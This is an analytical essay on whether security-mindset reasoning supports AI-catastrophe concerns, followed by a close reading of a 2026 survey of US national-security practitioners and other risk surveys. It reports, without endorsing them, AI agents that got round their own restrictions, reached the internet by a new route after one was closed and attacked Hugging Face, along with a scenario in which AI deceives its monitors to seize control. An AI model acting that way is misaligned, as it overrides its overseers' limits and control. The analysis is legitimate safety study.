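The argument for putting the burden of proof on AI companies starts from the security mindset, the habit of treating a system as unsafe until there is a good argument that it withstands an intelligent attacker. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm that came with a card to mail in for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Some readers objected that good engineers study failure too. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study failures caused by things without intelligence, such as floods or lightning.

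Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and not a security practitioner, applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input can receive about 10^2400 different inputs, and he supposes that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input then has one chance in 10^2300 of causing misbehavior, so a tester who tried a billion a second would not find such an input before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might find one directly. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't strictly require an enemy, because any process that systematically selects for unusual outcomes can find states that the designers never considered.

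He then separates the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that somebody will steal the file of passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key. A better programmer stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the password. The system then stays fairly safe even if somebody steals the file. Hiding more keys doesn't achieve this. If an attacker had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of seven keys, the chance of finding them all would be one in ten million. But a single bug that lets the attacker read the whole disk exposes all seven, and the chance of such a bug might itself be 10 percent. (The percentages are invented.)

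When Yudkowsky was discussing how to measure an AI system's improvement while it ran overnight, the other person said it was unlikely to improve much in that time. Yudkowsky replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess, and that the system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a person approves more. He also argued for listing the abilities the system may use, because a list of forbidden abilities works only if someone thinks of everything that belongs on it. Network defenders already use lists of permitted programs to control what runs on a computer.

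His follow-up, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, argues that this matters most for a new kind of system, because its builders have to invent good practice themselves, while somebody building a simple website can look up how other people protect theirs.

Security people also dislike small anomalies that do no damage. Yudkowsky uses a story from *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a piece by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Companies sent emails from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The agents' message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 was a similar anomaly.

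The cipher analogy has two weaknesses. A cipher stays the same while people attack it, as AES has since it became a standard in 2001, but AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after the first. A cipher that changed that often could never build up the record of failed attacks that makes cryptographers trust it. The analogy also assumes that people lose little by waiting, but they usually have no equally good alternative to AI in the meantime.

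The analogy can also prove less than it seems to. A participant in one online exchange about the two rules argued that a developer can fairly ask for a demonstration when a critic says a program has a particular flaw. But if the developer claims 99.99999 percent confidence that the program has no critical flaws, the critic can doubt this without naming one. Practically every large program ever written has had flaws, so the developer's claim is the surprising one.

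Cryptographers presume that new schemes are weak. By the same standard, a company that says it has reliable control of its AI models should justify that claim to the public. But the claim that AI will probably kill everybody is about one particular failure, and a critic needs more to support it than the fact that nobody has proved the system safe. The cryptographic scheme HAWK, for example, turned out to be weak, but nobody was hurt.

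Sceptics have pressed this point against people who do predict extinction. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) finds predictions of AI doom less concrete than predictions of nuclear war or a pandemic. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint still has force, because a government can't work out what to prepare for from a theory that no observation could count against.

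### Is there an attacker?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the security mindset is the wrong tool for most of the problem. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) argues that security is an unusual field because it has intelligent attackers, and that a trained model is not an attacker. When somebody tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice, the attack comes from the user, not the model.

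Thomas Dullien, a vulnerability researcher better known as Halvar Flake, reaches a similar view from the mathematics of language models. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, he is baffled that intelligent people attribute almost magical human powers to what he sees as matrix multiplication. He compares wondering whether a language model will wake up to asking a meteorologist whether a weather simulation will wake up. Mill (2025) quotes this passage with some sympathy. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke writes that Dullien would rather say a model generates undesirable sequences than say it has misaligned values. Goedecke accepts Dullien's account of how the models work but still defends describing them in human terms.

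A reader of Pope's essay replied that the argument applies to chatbots but not to agents. When a model has to pursue a goal over a long period, any restriction that blocks the goal gives it a reason to look for a workaround. This fits Yudkowsky's point that selection alone is enough to cause such problems, even if nobody is hostile.

If Pope is right, models shouldn't search for ways past their own restrictions when no user is attacking them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did so without any user tricking them, and after OpenAI closed one route to the internet, agents in new runs found another. Pope's objection is now much weaker for agents on long tasks than it was for the chatbots of 2023. Dullien's choice of words is harder to test, but describing the agents as "trying to pass the test" predicts the second route better than describing them as "generating sequences", even if both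 descriptions are true.

Pope's partial defence is that developers shouldn't reward a model for bad actions in training. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more common during one training run, so better training might make it rarer again. His critics answer that a model in the real world may encounter a harmful option that never came up in training. The 2026 incidents, which all happened in hacking tests, don't settle this disagreement.

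There is better evidence on outside attackers. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defences for AI systems, joined Anthropic in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which he and his co-authors published that October, tested 12 recent defences meant to keep language models from being tricked. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. One participant in the exchange about the two rules had said that AI, unlike software, had no long list of failed safety claims to justify a presumption of weakness. Carlini's work supplies much of that list for defences against malicious users. It doesn't supply one for catastrophes, and the attackers in it were people, as Pope would have expected.

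### Will the danger be visible in time?

Schneier expects to see new dangers early, and he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks to explain why. Brooks says that before anybody builds a machine that wants to kill us, somebody will build a less intelligent one that is merely belligerent. Even earlier, there will be "arrogant unpleasant machines", then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, so people will have plenty of chances to change course.

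*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, gives the usual objection. Companies fix the bugs that visibly cost them money and leave many others alone. A very capable AI system with harmful goals would have no reason to reduce the company's revenue before its plan had succeeded. If the objection is right, a period of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, since a dangerous system would behave just as well during that period as a safe one.

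Brooks could be wrong because a serious harm might come with no milder version before it, or because milder versions might come and people might fail to act. The events of 2026 are evidence of the second. OpenAI had about six weeks between seeing an agent use a message board and the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. There is less evidence so far of AI systems behaving well to cause harm later. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, though AISI reported signs of possible deception in its own tests.

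The time between the stages also matters. Zico Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board and co-founded the AI security company Gray Swan. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), he expected three dangers to arrive in order: outsiders manipulating other people's AI agents, then users doing harm with capable models, then AI systems doing harm themselves. The order has roughly held. Anthropic caught a criminal using Claude to run intrusions in August 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in came 11 months later. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow roughly 34-fold in two years. A government that needs two years to pass a law would still be responding to systems that were a nuisance when hostile ones arrived.

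Kolter also thought in February 2025 that systems running only inside AI companies wouldn't be the main concern in the near future. Seventeen months later, nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. The public can't see early warnings from a system it doesn't know about. Kolter did say that loss of control had long seemed very hypothetical to him but was becoming much more tangible. He also said that nobody had a science for measuring how much any piece of research reduces the risk, so people were going on "vibes".

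### Does the physical world get in the way?

Dullien's main attack on the extinction argument, *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), disputes a scenario in which an AI system improves itself, gains an immense technological lead, and persuades people to build something that kills everyone. He thinks the people who proposed this scenario have spent too much time with software, where theory and practice nearly match.

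Dullien argues that most practical knowledge never reaches a textbook, so an AI system that has only read textbooks would lack it. Textbooks are full of biased coins, for example, but when he and another mathematician spent an evening trying to make one with pliers and tape, they found it very hard to get even a reliable 52 to 48 split without ruining the coin. He assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document from the major chipmakers, yet China still can't make the most advanced chips. A new design also needs real experiments, which take time however clever the designer is. Making a single wafer of chips takes five to eight weeks or more.

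His other argument comes from wargaming. Every move in a real conflict can go wrong and give the opponent an opening, but the AI in these stories makes a long series of moves without anybody noticing. If, for example, each move had a 95 percent chance of escaping notice, a series of twenty would go entirely unnoticed about 36 percent of the time. That is a serious obstacle to a secret plan, though no one would want to rely on it as the only protection.

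A reader of the newsletter Pessimists Archive accepted that physical limits exist but asked whether they would take effect before or after AI became able to destroy the world. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives a fuller reply that, like the Existential Risk Observatory's, relies on no exotic technology. Its title refers to the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while technicians saw normal readings on their screens. In its scenario, AI systems first advise companies and governments, then run factories and weapons that people built for profit or defence, and deceive the people supposed to be monitoring them. Killing everyone is easier in this scenario than first automating the economy so that the machines can keep running afterwards.

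This largely answers Dullien's point about experiments, because people would do the experiments themselves over several years. But it makes the scenario slower and dependent on human consent. A commenter pointed out that the essay had conceded the case for regulating what AI controls instead of how intelligent it is. The scenario fails if people keep control of the dangerous machinery, which a network defender would call access control, or if other AI systems stop the hostile one. The essay's answer is that competition would push people to hand the machinery over. That is a claim about how companies and armies behave, and physics offers little evidence for or against it.

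Dullien's argument would be seriously weakened if an AI system ran a laboratory or a factory with almost no human help, or took a physical product from design to use much faster than people can. The 2026 cyber and cryptographic results show neither. AI did best where a computer could easily check the answer, as with HAWK, and Dullien had already said that machines have an advantage in games with fixed rules and easy scoring. Mythos's success against the industrial computers in Cooling Tower comes closest to a counterexample, but those computers were simulated. Mythos 5 also failed to raise the money for a phone number, a small task compared with what taking over the world would require.

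### A normal technology with normal defences

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could become very powerful, but they still expect people to manage it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and argue that its effects will take decades, because organizations have to rebuild their work around a new technology and do so most slowly where mistakes can kill people. They also argue that people would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones, where a badly misaligned system would fail.

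They also think the best defences lie outside the model. Nothing in a request for a polite email about an invoice shows whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can use other clues. Companies can also limit what an AI system can access, log what it does and shut it off when it goes wrong. They think society should put more effort into withstanding failures and less into preventing people from having powerful AI. Schneier and Raghavan recommend something similar for old industrial equipment.

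The best reply is that people remove controls that become annoying. Buck Shlegeris, who interviewed Kolter, had built an agent that made him press a key before it ran each command. Shlegeris expected people to drop the key press, because checking everything would be extremely unpleasant for anyone who wanted a lot of work out of the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view would look much weaker if ordinary controls failed when people used them properly, or if organizations handed over critical work before anyone had shown that the systems were reliable. The Hugging Face incident is partial evidence that controls can fail this way, because the agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested, though other safeguards were off. The NCSC's finding that AI had enabled no new class of attack supports the normal-technology view. The 2026 incidents happened in tests, so they provide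 little evidence about the speed of adoption.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has assessed software for nuclear plants, objects to how the AI debate uses the word "safety". In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, she says that AI researchers often use it to mean agreement with human values. Safety engineers use it to mean preventing specific harms from a specific system in a specific setting. They describe where the system will operate, then list the hazards, and only then judge whether the risk is acceptable. Khlaaf borrows the idea of a defined operating domain from self-driving cars, where a manufacturer might approve a car only for motorways in dry weather. This method can't assess the claim that "an AI might end humanity", because the claim doesn't specify a system or a setting.

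Selling a general-purpose model for almost any use hardly excuses a company from the burden of proof, even if it means nobody can write the description in advance. No regulator would license a reactor just because its builder found the hazards too varied to list. Khlaaf rejects vague predictions of doom, but her method still puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the cipher rule does.

An accident that no competent hazard analysis would have listed would count against her approach, but most of the 2026 incidents could have been listed. Any analysis of a hacking test should include the agent reaching the internet among its first hazards, and that entry would have covered most of what went wrong in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Hundreds of agents organizing themselves on a message board would have been harder to foresee, at least before July.

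### Who gains from alarm?

Security practitioners have a record of overstating threats, and some of them say so. According to Slashdot's review of Schneier's book *Schneier on Security*, the US Department of Homeland Security spent tens of billions of dollars, much of it on threats that posed very little danger, such as shoe bombs and liquid explosives. lc's *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* explains how this happens in computer security. Alarming predictions raise the importance and pay of the people who make them. The field also attracts people who already think the problem is large. And nobody remembers a false alarm three years later, while a correct one makes a reputation, so people have an incentive to list everything that could go wrong. lc adds that AI-risk researchers seem extraordinarily sincere and that their funding depends little on how likely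 doom looks, but thinks the bias in who gets credit applies to them too.

Alarm about catastrophic AI risk may bring AI companies looser rules as well as higher valuations. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that talk of speculative catastrophes lets the companies replace established safety standards with their own weaker thresholds.

A motive for making a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Companies can also have motives to play down a risk. A company that has just broken into somebody else's servers would want the public to see the break-in as a minor operational failure, and Anthropic's first judgement of its own incidents was milder than its second.

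Claims are therefore more credible when they hurt the people making them. HAWK's own designers helped verify the attack that ended their scheme, which is hard to explain as marketing, so the suspicion that AI companies were inventing their models' abilities weakened in 2026. But the rumours that November that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption were a new example of exaggeration.

Carlini's opinions are hard to explain by motive, because Anthropic pays him and he has spent much of his career showing that AI defences don't work. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He asks readers to keep similarly wide error bars.

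Carlini's essay *Are large language models worth it?*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025, starts with current harms, such as pollution from powering data centres and chatbots that encourage vulnerable people's delusions. It then covers job losses and deliberate misuse, and ends with the possibility that misaligned AI kills everyone. Carlini thinks people who work on one end of this list shouldn't dismiss the other. Many of his colleagues in security treat the two as competing for attention. With a fixed budget they partly do compete, but restricting what an AI agent can access helps against both a thief and a runaway system.

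In a talk in March 2026, Carlini described using Claude to find flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than twenty years. A vulnerability researcher would accept these findings as a proof of concept for misuse. Carlini has no comparable demonstration for extinction, and his wide error bars are close to what lc's reader asked of people who lack one.

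## What surveys of security professionals show

Most people in security don't publish their views on AI risk, and those who do, such as Carlini, Dullien and Schneier, may not be typical. A survey can ask a larger group the same questions. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security practitioners how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. IST said it knew of no earlier public data on their views.

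### Who answered IST's survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

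IST recruited respondents through professional networks, asked them to suggest colleagues, and offered each $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this method probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. Of the respondents, 85 percent work on AI risks or opportunities as part of their jobs.

About 26 percent of respondents, or some 29 people, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. By a rough calculation, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey would have said the same, to 77 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share can't be determined from the survey.

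The funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions. A funder can't change what respondents such as retired generals think, but it may influence which questions a survey includes.

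The larger limitation for this report is the respondents' mix of expertise. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise and 35 percent named defence, but only about 16 percent named cybersecurity. That last figure comes from a chart covering only respondents with government experience, so it represents about 15 people. Cryptography wasn't among the fields listed. The survey is therefore good evidence of what American security officials think, but weak evidence of what people who defend networks or break ciphers think.

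The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. In the survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that the recent loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed. The attack on Hugging Face had in fact ended two days before the survey closed, but the public didn't know about it yet. The answers are best read as a baseline from before people had evidence of these incidents.

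### Misuse, and then loss of control

IST asked respondents to choose the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Seventy-two percent chose misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent chose automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency" to AI tied for third at 39 percent.

The question's wording probably helped misuse rank first, since someone with ten years at the Pentagon who is asked about threats to US national security will naturally think of an adversary. Still, 39 percent chose a danger that doesn't require an adversary. This is the slow form of loss of control described in the *International AI Safety Report*, in which people stop exercising oversight. One respondent described it as not knowing what people had handed over to AI, which backups it had quietly eliminated, and "what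 human skills atrophied".

IST also asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters towards both ends, so relatively few respondents gave an answer near the median.

It is unclear what respondents thought they were estimating. The Institute for Security and Technology press release describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but the findings in the full report don't include that condition. Nothing close to the scenario with that condition has happened, but without it, someone could reasonably say that the event happened in July 2026, when agents acted outside human direction for days before people cut them off. The press release also says that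 33 percent of respondents expected this scenario within ten years, which is a different claim from a median probability of 33 percent, because the median could be 33 percent even if no respondent thought the scenario more likely than not.

Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede an AI system with human-level abilities in all domains. On this question, 39 percent were confident, 5 percent were very confident, and 39 percent were sceptical. Brooks's argument that belligerent machines will arrive before murderous ones therefore has some support among officials, but is not a consensus view. In their written answers, several respondents said that a warning might not help because no framework exists for acting on one.

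Another group of respondents, a minority, rejected the framing. One wrote that terms such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) weren't useful for policy, and others thought companies manipulated the definitions to attract investment. The median respondent expected AGI in 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site Metaculus. The dates are relevant to the 33 percent figure because someone who expects human-level AI in 2032 has more reason to worry about the next ten years than someone who expects it decades later.

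### How many expect a catastrophe

IST defined a catastrophe as an event that AI causes before 2050 and that kills more than 10 million people. About a quarter of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10 percent, and 40 percent gave it at least 5 percent. Most answers were lower, typically between 1 and 5 percent. A majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

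These respondents evidently don't equate loss of control with catastrophe, since their median estimate was 33 percent for loss of control by 2036 but below 5 percent for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people before 2050. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it suggests that a typical respondent thought a loss of control had less than a 15 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe. The true figure would be lower still, because some of the catastrophes they had in mind would come from people using AI as a weapon. On this view, most losses of control would be accidents that somebody stops or slow changes that don't kill people on that scale, but the survey data can't show which.

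These estimates can be compared with the risk of nuclear war, a threat that the same people know. Hellman's figure of 1 percent a year for nuclear war amounts to about a 21 percent chance by 2050, and his range of 0.3 to 3 percent a year amounts to 7 to 52 percent. The quarter of respondents who gave AI at least 10 percent therefore placed it roughly in the range for nuclear war, and the majority placed it below that range. The comparison is loose because a nuclear war could kill fewer than 10 million people. IST didn't publish a comparable estimate for nuclear war from its own respondents, which would have been the most useful number for ranking the two.

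The answers are also too spread out to base a budget on. In the invented example of a government choosing between two threats, AI became the higher priority when the probability of catastrophe reached 0.1 percent a year, assuming a loss of $10 trillion. That adds up to about 2.4 percent by 2050, roughly the middle of the range where most answers fell. Two officials who both answered "between 1 and 5 percent" could still disagree about which threat deserved the money.

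Smaller groups answered extra questions on their own fields, and their answers fit RAND's description of AI as an accelerant. Of the 42 people who took the nuclear section, 62 percent put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share chose people trusting the machine too readily under time pressure. In written answers, they generally worried more about accidental nuclear use, for example after a false warning during a crisis, than about a deliberate strike. RAND also considered this route to nuclear war more likely than a launch by the AI itself.

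The biological and chemical section had only 25 respondents. About 70 percent thought AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of bioweapons or would within two to three years, and 52 percent thought it helped attackers more than defenders. They disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Several insisted that growing, storing and spreading a pathogen is much harder than designing one, as Urbina's team had said about chemical weapons.

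### What the cybersecurity group said

The cybersecurity section comes closest to the views of network defenders. It also had 42 respondents, who chose to take it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, but about 15 former and serving officials named cybersecurity as their field. The two are hard to reconcile unless many of the other respondents came from outside government or the description is loose.

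Eighty-eight percent of respondents expected AI to bring significant or transformational improvements to defence, but 57 percent expected it to tilt the balance towards attackers. These answers are compatible because AI can help both sides but help attackers more.

| Use of AI by attackers | Share calling it a critical risk |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws and turning them into attacks | 52 percent |
| Deceiving people, for example by email | 35 percent |
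| Scouting targets | 25 percent |
| New attack techniques | 23 percent |
| Analysing content to automate threats | 10 percent |

The ranking fits what AI had been shown to do by the time of the survey, which was to find flaws and write exploits. It also fits the NCSC's judgement that AI hadn't enabled any new class of attack. One respondent didn't think AI would break security, but expected it to be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". When asked about the main challenges ahead, 70 percent of respondents put the speed of attacks in their top three, 68 percent the lower skill attackers need, and 57 percent the number of attacks.

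These respondents worried most about the operators that Schneier and Raghavan also worry about. One respondent named water companies, rural power suppliers and municipal systems as the highest-risk targets because they have so little money for defence. When asked about AI systems connected to each other, respondents most often named a failure that cascades from one system to the next as the greatest risk. AISI's simulations provide no evidence about this part of the path to catastrophe.

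Respondents also said how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 26 percent weren't confident or thought it might be impossible. Another 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built. A network defender would give the same answer about any intruder, and it also fits the July incidents, in which the agents were easy to stop because of where they were running.

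Respondents broadly supported regulation, though the press release overstates how strongly. It says that 93 percent favoured mandatory regulations for AI cyber risks, but in the report 93 percent favoured some kind of standard. Of all respondents, 36 percent wanted federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, 31 percent wanted sector-by-sector standards, and 26 percent wanted mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

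All 111 respondents were also asked about an AI catastrophe, but IST hasn't published the answers by field. A breakdown wouldn't help much anyway. If 4 of 16 cybersecurity specialists gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the true share among similar specialists could be from about 10 to 50 percent.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a much larger survey, which Darktrace conducted in early 2026 with more than 1,500 corporate security leaders. It found that 96 percent agreed AI makes defenders faster, and that attackers were using AI to launch new attacks in numbers that overwhelmed security teams. Darktrace sells AI-based security products and benefits from both findings, so they deserve some caution. The results IST cites cover the speed and number of attacks and include no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

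### AI experts and forecasters

Other surveys have asked AI experts and forecasters about similar dangers, with very different definitions of a catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the largest recent survey. It asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

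The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no extra measures. They put the chance at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 percent for AI misalignment. With what the researchers called pragmatic mitigations, those estimates fell to 12 and 9 percent.

Figures like these look far more alarming than IST's, but much of the difference comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. Saeri and colleagues would count a cyber attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody, which is only ten times the cost of NotPetya. A practitioner could easily think such an attack likely by 2030 while doubting that AI would kill 10 million people by 2050.

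The averages differ too. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 2 percent and one says 90, the mean is about 11 percent, but the median is 2. Adding the risks together would also be a mistake. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely, but the researchers warn that the risks are probably correlated and that they didn't ask about the combined chance.

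The order of the risks is easier to compare across the two surveys than the percentages. In both, deliberate misuse ranks above AI acting on its own, though by a smaller margin in the Delphi study. The two groups overlap, which makes their agreement less convincing. Tkeshelashvili is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, most of whom took part as experts.

An older exercise did compare AI directly with nuclear and biological threats. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament with 169 participants, including specialists and superforecasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the tournament's median estimates of the chance of any such catastrophe by 2100 as 20 percent among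 specialists and 9 percent among superforecasters.

Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about the order of the threats as well as their size. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4 percent, an AI catastrophe at about 2 percent and a biological one at 1.8 percent. AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent, while nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear one at 8 percent. Part of the difference in ranking may come from the choice of specialists, since people who think a danger is large are more likely to make a career of studying it.

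| Group | Harm in question | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners, 2026 | More than 10 million deaths caused by AI | Before 2050 | 26 percent of them gave at least 10 percent |
| AI experts, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or similar harm, from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | By late 2030 | Mean of 21 percent |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Death of more than 10 percent of humanity because of AI | By 2100 | Median of 12 percent |
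| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | By 2100 | Median of about 2 percent |

The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, 80 times IST's and 800 times the Delphi study's. Converting one row of the table into another requires knowing how quickly the probability falls as the number of deaths rises, and people disagree about that.

Comparing the two groups' forecasting accuracy has not yet settled the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that they had done about equally well overall. More questions have a deadline of 2030. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, these should show whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold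 different views about the long run.

Superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.01 percent, and AI specialists gave it 0.35 percent. If none occurs by then, both groups will have been right to consider it very unlikely, and the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.003, too little to show whose estimate was better.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* repeats the question about the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, from any cause and from AI in particular, and adds questions about smaller disasters and losses from cybercrime. Security practitioners aren't currently one of the panel's groups. If the institute also put these questions to cryptographers and network defenders, their answers could be compared with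 those of the other groups.

### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, a different group from IST's 111 respondents. Two thirds were academics, and roughly one in ten of the about 1,090 people he emailed answered. He asked whether they agreed with statements instead of asking for probabilities. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A person can hold both opinions, as Schneier more or less does.

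Field also asked respondents how well they knew the ideas behind concerns about catastrophic risk. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had only heard of it or didn't know it at all. Another was scalable oversight, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with that idea, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they misbehave, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

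Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His data are also consistent with the reverse, that people who are already worried about AI risk choose to read about it. The 15 percent represents only about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, which in most cases argued that advanced technology was dangerous, and their opinions barely changed. A short passage can't substitute for years of reading, but the result gives his explanation little support.

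Either explanation implies a bias in IST's survey, because more than 93 percent of its respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy and would have come across these arguments. Whether reading the arguments makes people worry or worried people seek them out, security officials who have never dealt with AI would probably give lower numbers, but that wouldn't make those numbers more accurate. A cryptographer who has never read about loss of control may be free of the field's assumptions, or may just not have thought about the problem.

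### How much risk is acceptable?

IST named its project the AI Risk Barometer partly after Arthur Compton, the physicist who in 1942 had to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton needed to know the chance of disaster and the highest chance he would accept, and IST asked its respondents for the same two numbers about AI.

The survey asked respondents how much risk of a catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or more, including the 12 percent of respondents who would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. Nobody has the authority to set one limit for everyone, and some respondents chose limits at least twentyfold apart despite sharing a profession and country.

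IST's headline result combines the two numbers. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25 | 45 percent |
| In the same range | 9 | 16 percent |
| Lower | 22 | 39 percent |

The first two rows together make up the 61 percent who put the risk "at or above" their own limit. That description is fair, but parts of the report go further. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, which is true of only 45 percent. The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate could be slightly above or below their limit. The foreword also refers to a majority of respondents, although the 34 people in the first two rows are 31 percent of everyone who took the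 survey. The 61 percent comes from a group of 56, so chance alone means that the true share among similar people could be anywhere from about 48 to 72 percent.

Most respondents have served the US government, and their profession has strong reasons to value American leadership in AI. Yet 25 respondents said they expected a higher risk than they would accept in return for that leadership.

Those 25 may not want to stop. Suppose an official puts the risk at 10 percent and the most she would accept at 5 percent, but thinks that if the United States slowed down alone, other countries would continue and the risk would fall only to 9 percent. She could still oppose slowing down, because the country would give up the benefits and remove only a tenth of the risk. The decision depends on how much each policy would reduce the risk, which IST didn't ask about.

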